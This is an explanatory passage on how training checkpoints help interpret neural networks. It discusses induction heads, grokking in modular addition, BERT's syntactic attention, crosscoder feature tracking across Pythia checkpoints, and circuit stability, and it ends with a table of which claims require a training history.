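Olsson and colleagues regard ablation as by far their strongest evidence. In small transformers built only from attention heads, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they switched off the induction heads. A researcher can do this test on a finished network. The training history mattered most for the largest models, for which Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and mainly correlational evidence.

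A finished induction head also doesn't show how long it took to form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) calculated this time for a simplified transformer. It grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the training needed. They also proved that training could move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the induction head.

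The formation of induction heads causes a visible bump in the average loss, but most changes are too small to show up there. To isolate the skill of carrying a 1 in addition, Kangaslahti and colleagues had to split the loss by example and by direction of weight change. When they split it by individual weights instead of directions, the share of carries in their best group fell from 97% to 79%, and only about 2% of the groups improved suddenly after the average loss had gone flat. This suggests that skills can arrive through coordinated changes to many weights, which someone watching the weights one at a time would mostly miss.

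In the English model, the loss also fell for some groups of phrases while it rose for others. Movement in one direction reduced the loss on phrases that rename a noun, such as "my brother, a doctor", but increased it on similar phrases that were items in a list. The decreases were generally larger than the increases, and the final loss shows only the net result.

### Progress that the test score hides

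Some networks memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this *grokking*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that had to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the test pairs right.

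The researchers began with the finished network and worked out how it adds. It converts each number to an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this on five circles at once, and going from one number to the next means a different turn on each. For a circle with frequency k, the turn is w = 2πk/113, and the frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network computes an answer in three steps:

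1. It converts the inputs a and b to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each circle.
2. It combines these with the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and a similar rule for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles.

For the correct answer, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5, if we ignore the slightly different importance the network gives to each circle. One circle would not be enough to identify the correct answer, because on the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. Over all five circles, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

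Ablations confirmed this account. When the researchers removed all frequencies except the five from the network's outputs, its loss fell by 70%. When they instead blocked the parts of the hidden layer's activity that carry those five, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues then used the mechanism they found in the finished network to examine earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss with only the five frequencies left in the outputs, so it falls as the network learns to rotate. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with just those frequencies removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network starts to depend on rotation.

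| Phase | Passes through the training data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while test loss and restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly fell, and the weights shrank sharply |

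The network built its method of addition over 8,000 passes through the training data, while the training and test curves stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped later, when training removed what the network had memorised. The researchers attribute this removal to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, because adding by rotation needs smaller weights than memorising does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar restriction did not show this delayed jump, known as grokking.

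According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method, and correctly predicted a reverse effect called ungrokking. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples. Correctly predicting a new effect supports an explanation better than fitting one curve does.

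Researchers have to understand the finished mechanism before they can apply these measures to earlier checkpoints. A developer watching the network at pass 5,000 would not know which five frequencies to keep. The measures also apply only to this task, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### What has to come early

BERT learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs these heads to learn grammar. Finished models trained from different random seeds showed no correlation between the strength of these links and the models' abilities, which suggested that BERT might not need the heads.

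The training history suggested otherwise. In each of three runs, the structure appeared abruptly at the start of a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Later in the same drop, the model's scores jumped on a test of whether it preferred grammatical sentences to similar ungrammatical ones.

To find out whether the first change was necessary for the second, the researchers added a term to the loss:

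L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

Here γ is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words, and the sum covers all such pairs in a sentence. A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ encourages it. When Chen and colleagues discouraged it throughout training, the model never learned complex grammar. When they encouraged it throughout, the model improved faster at first but ended up worse than an ordinary model.

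Penalizing the grammatical structure for only the first 3,000 steps produced a model that was better at step 100,000 than one trained without the penalty, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The timing mattered because, under the penalty, the model began to develop a different strategy at around step 6,000. Removing the penalty during that change produced the worst models, and keeping it longer hindered the grammatical structure even after the penalty ended.

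The permanent penalty alone is not conclusive, because it stops heads from attending to the words that grammar depends on, and so may harm grammar directly as well as by preventing the structure from forming. The effects of the temporary penalties are harder to explain this way, because those models spent most of their training without one. Chen and colleagues point out that switching off a head in a finished model can show at most whether the model needs the head now, not whether it needed the head to learn.

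In 2017 Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the training images at the start of training, much as a cataract blurs a child's vision, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network's accuracy never fully recovered, however long it trained on sharp images. Turning the images upside down for a while did no lasting damage. The researchers called the sensitive stage a critical period, by analogy with animals. Someone with only the final weights could measure the lower accuracy but would have little chance of tracing it to the blurred images from early in training.

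### Structures whose use has changed

Biderman and colleagues cite units in image classifiers that respond to only one class as an example of a structure left over from early training. In 2023 Omkar Ranadive and colleagues followed such units through the training of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Many appeared in the first few passes through the data, and most then faded. Switching them off did more harm early in training than later. Preventing them from forming early in training made the final network worse, but preventing them later made little difference.

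These results explain why Ari Morcos and colleagues found that a finished network doesn't especially need its most selective units. The early checkpoints show that such units were useful earlier in training, though a reader of that study could easily have concluded that they were an accident and had never been useful.

Attention heads can also change their role. According to *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the first-layer heads of a two-layer transformer contributed directly to its answers early in training. By the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The cut left their connections to the second layer intact, so the finished network may still have needed those heads.

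A network can also lose an ability during training. Biderman and colleagues cite one study in which in-context learning occurred only early in training, and another in which language models relied less on induction heads for a task after memorising it in their weights. Someone who examined only the first study's final checkpoint might conclude that the model had never been able to learn from its context.

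### Stuck or only slow

Jeevesh Juneja's text classifiers fell into clusters, including one that mostly ignored word order and a better one that relied on grammar. Saphra, who worked on that study, writes in The Gradient that the researchers suspected some training runs had become trapped in the worse cluster. But the final networks would also fit an explanation in which every network passed through the worse cluster on its way to the better one, and some runs were just slower.

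The researchers examined several checkpoints to decide whether the worse cluster was a trap or only a stage in training. If it were only a stage, the networks in it should have begun to drift away. Instead, networks near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of their own cluster as training continued. Some networks did move to a better cluster, so the worse one did not trap every run.

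This is good evidence that networks stayed trapped for as long as the runs lasted, but they might have escaped with more training. The modular-addition network would also have seemed stuck to anyone who followed only its test accuracy for the first 9,000 passes.

One checkpoint is sometimes enough to tell whether a network is stuck, because the gradients can be calculated without further training. Suppose two XOR networks both have an output bias of 0.5 and give 0.5 for all four inputs. In the first, both hidden units receive negative sums for every input, so they are always inactive. All the gradients are zero, and further training will not help. In the second, h1 and h2 are the working units of the counting network, but their output weights are still zero. The gradient for the weight from h2 is 0.25, so training will change that weight and the network can improve. In a large network that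 trains on a small batch of examples at a time, the gradients vary from batch to batch and are almost never exactly zero, so researchers usually have to keep training the network to find out whether it is stuck.

### Tracking features from one checkpoint to the next

Sparse autoencoders can list the features in a checkpoint, but comparing the lists from two checkpoints is difficult, because the lists can differ even when the activations are the same. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem with a *crosscoder*, which they trained on many checkpoints at once. It reads the activations that each checkpoint θ produces for the same token, a^θ, and turns them into one shared list of features:

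f = σ(Σ_θ W_e^θ·a^θ + b_e)

Here σ is a function that sets most of the features to zero. The crosscoder then uses the shared list to reconstruct the activations of each checkpoint separately:

â^θ = W_d^θ·f + b_d^θ

Its training minimises

Σ_θ ‖a^θ − â^θ‖² + λ Σ_θ Σ_i Ω(f_i·‖d_i^θ‖)

The first part measures reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features using a function Ω. Here d_i^θ is the list of numbers that feature i adds to the reconstruction for checkpoint θ.

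Suppose the model has a feature for plural nouns at step 4,000 but not at step 512. Adding anything for this feature at step 512 would increase both the crosscoder's error and its penalty, so the crosscoder learns to make the vector d_i^θ almost zero at that step. The length of d_i^θ therefore indicates how strong the feature is at each checkpoint, and its direction shows which combination of units carries it.

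Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 of the 154 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features already existed in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, the directions of most features turned by almost a right angle, so a different combination of units came to represent the same thing.

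Most of the features that formed during training lasted, appearing in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appeared at step 1,000 could be present in 66% at most. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. But the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in when a feature peaks.

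The researchers also examined how the smaller model matches "are" to "teachers" in "The teachers near the desk are". During training, features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase that separates the noun from the verb. Three features each contributed most to the result at different times. An attribution graph of the finished model would show only the final arrangement.

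A crosscoder shows when a feature appears, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses it. Ge and colleagues therefore switched features off, and found that a few dozen were enough to disrupt or restore performance on simple tasks. In their study of words such as "lamb", Trott and Rivière switched off selected attention heads at each checkpoint and compared the damage with that from switching off random heads. The comparison makes it less likely that the effect would have been the same whichever heads were switched off.

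Even with this control, the checkpoints showed when the heads became useful but not what they did in general. Finding that out required a wider range of inputs. When the researchers varied the sentences, for example by moving the informative word further from "lamb", the heads in small models did badly and seemed simply to attend to the previous word. Heads in larger models did better.

Trott also found that the models began to distinguish meanings at around step 1,000, which is when the directions of Ge's features turned. This is weak evidence that the two changes are connected, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the changes could be hundreds of steps apart.

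### Methods that outlast their parts

A study of the final checkpoint would be a poor guide to earlier ones if networks constantly changed how they solved each problem. The best evidence that they don't comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on four simple tasks. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

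At each checkpoint, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the model that still achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance on the task. To test a candidate, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signals outside the candidate with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If "Mary" was still the more likely answer, the circuit was enough to produce it.

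Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head helped the model continue sequences of numbers until a head in a later layer took over that role towards the end of training, and the model's performance hardly changed.

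The model's method of finding the name was also stable. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a third group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Larger models used much the same method.

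On this task, a researcher with only the final checkpoint would have correctly described the method used for most of training, but would often have been wrong about which heads carried it out. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a label on a particular unit describes a detail that may not last, and that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same.

However, Tigges and colleagues identified the method at the end of training and tested for it only at checkpoints where all its parts were already present. They therefore could not have found a different, earlier method of the kind that Chen's models developed under the penalty. They also acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more than one solution, and that all their models come from one family.

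Their results also show that the apparent timing of a change depends on what researchers measure. They found induction heads in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. Using a crosscoder, Ge found that features for repeated patterns mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Perhaps the heads can copy in general well before the model develops separate features for particular kinds of repetition.

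### Which claims need a history

Researchers can usually establish what a network does now without its training history, but they always need that history to explain how the network came to do it. Establishing causes generally requires new training runs as well. The modular-addition network provides examples of all three.

| Claim | What someone needs to test it |
|---|---|
| The network adds by rotating around circles | The finished network, with ablations |
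| It memorised the training pairs before it learned to add | Earlier checkpoints |
| It was learning to rotate long before its test accuracy rose | Earlier checkpoints, and an understanding of the finished network |
| Weight decay made it stop memorising | New training runs with less weight decay or none |
| Every network trained on this task learns to rotate | Finished networks from many training runs |

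The last claim is false, because in 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition use a different method. They needed only finished networks to show this. More checkpoints from a single run would not have helped, because the question was about other runs.

The claim that a structure is useless is harder to classify. If switching off an attention head has no effect, the head may be left over from earlier in training, or another head may be doing the same work. Switching it off at earlier checkpoints can help distinguish these cases. If the head once mattered and its effect faded as a second head acquired the same behaviour, the second probably serves as a backup. Researchers can check this in the finished network by switching both off at once, using the training history to choose which pair to try. This saves a lot of work in a large model, because 1,000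 heads form almost 500,000 pairs.

Cammarata's *recursive generalization* is the claim that a unit acquires related meanings one after another. A list of the meanings a finished unit responds to doesn't show the order in which it acquired them. Checkpoints saved during training can show the order, but only an experiment that changes the training could show that one meaning led to the next.

Developers often continue to train models after releasing them, so a correct claim about the current weights may stop being true. Tigges's results suggest that a network's general method is more likely to stay the same after such an update than the role of any one head. A developer who monitors a particular head, for instance to detect unwanted behaviour, should repeat the ablation after every update.
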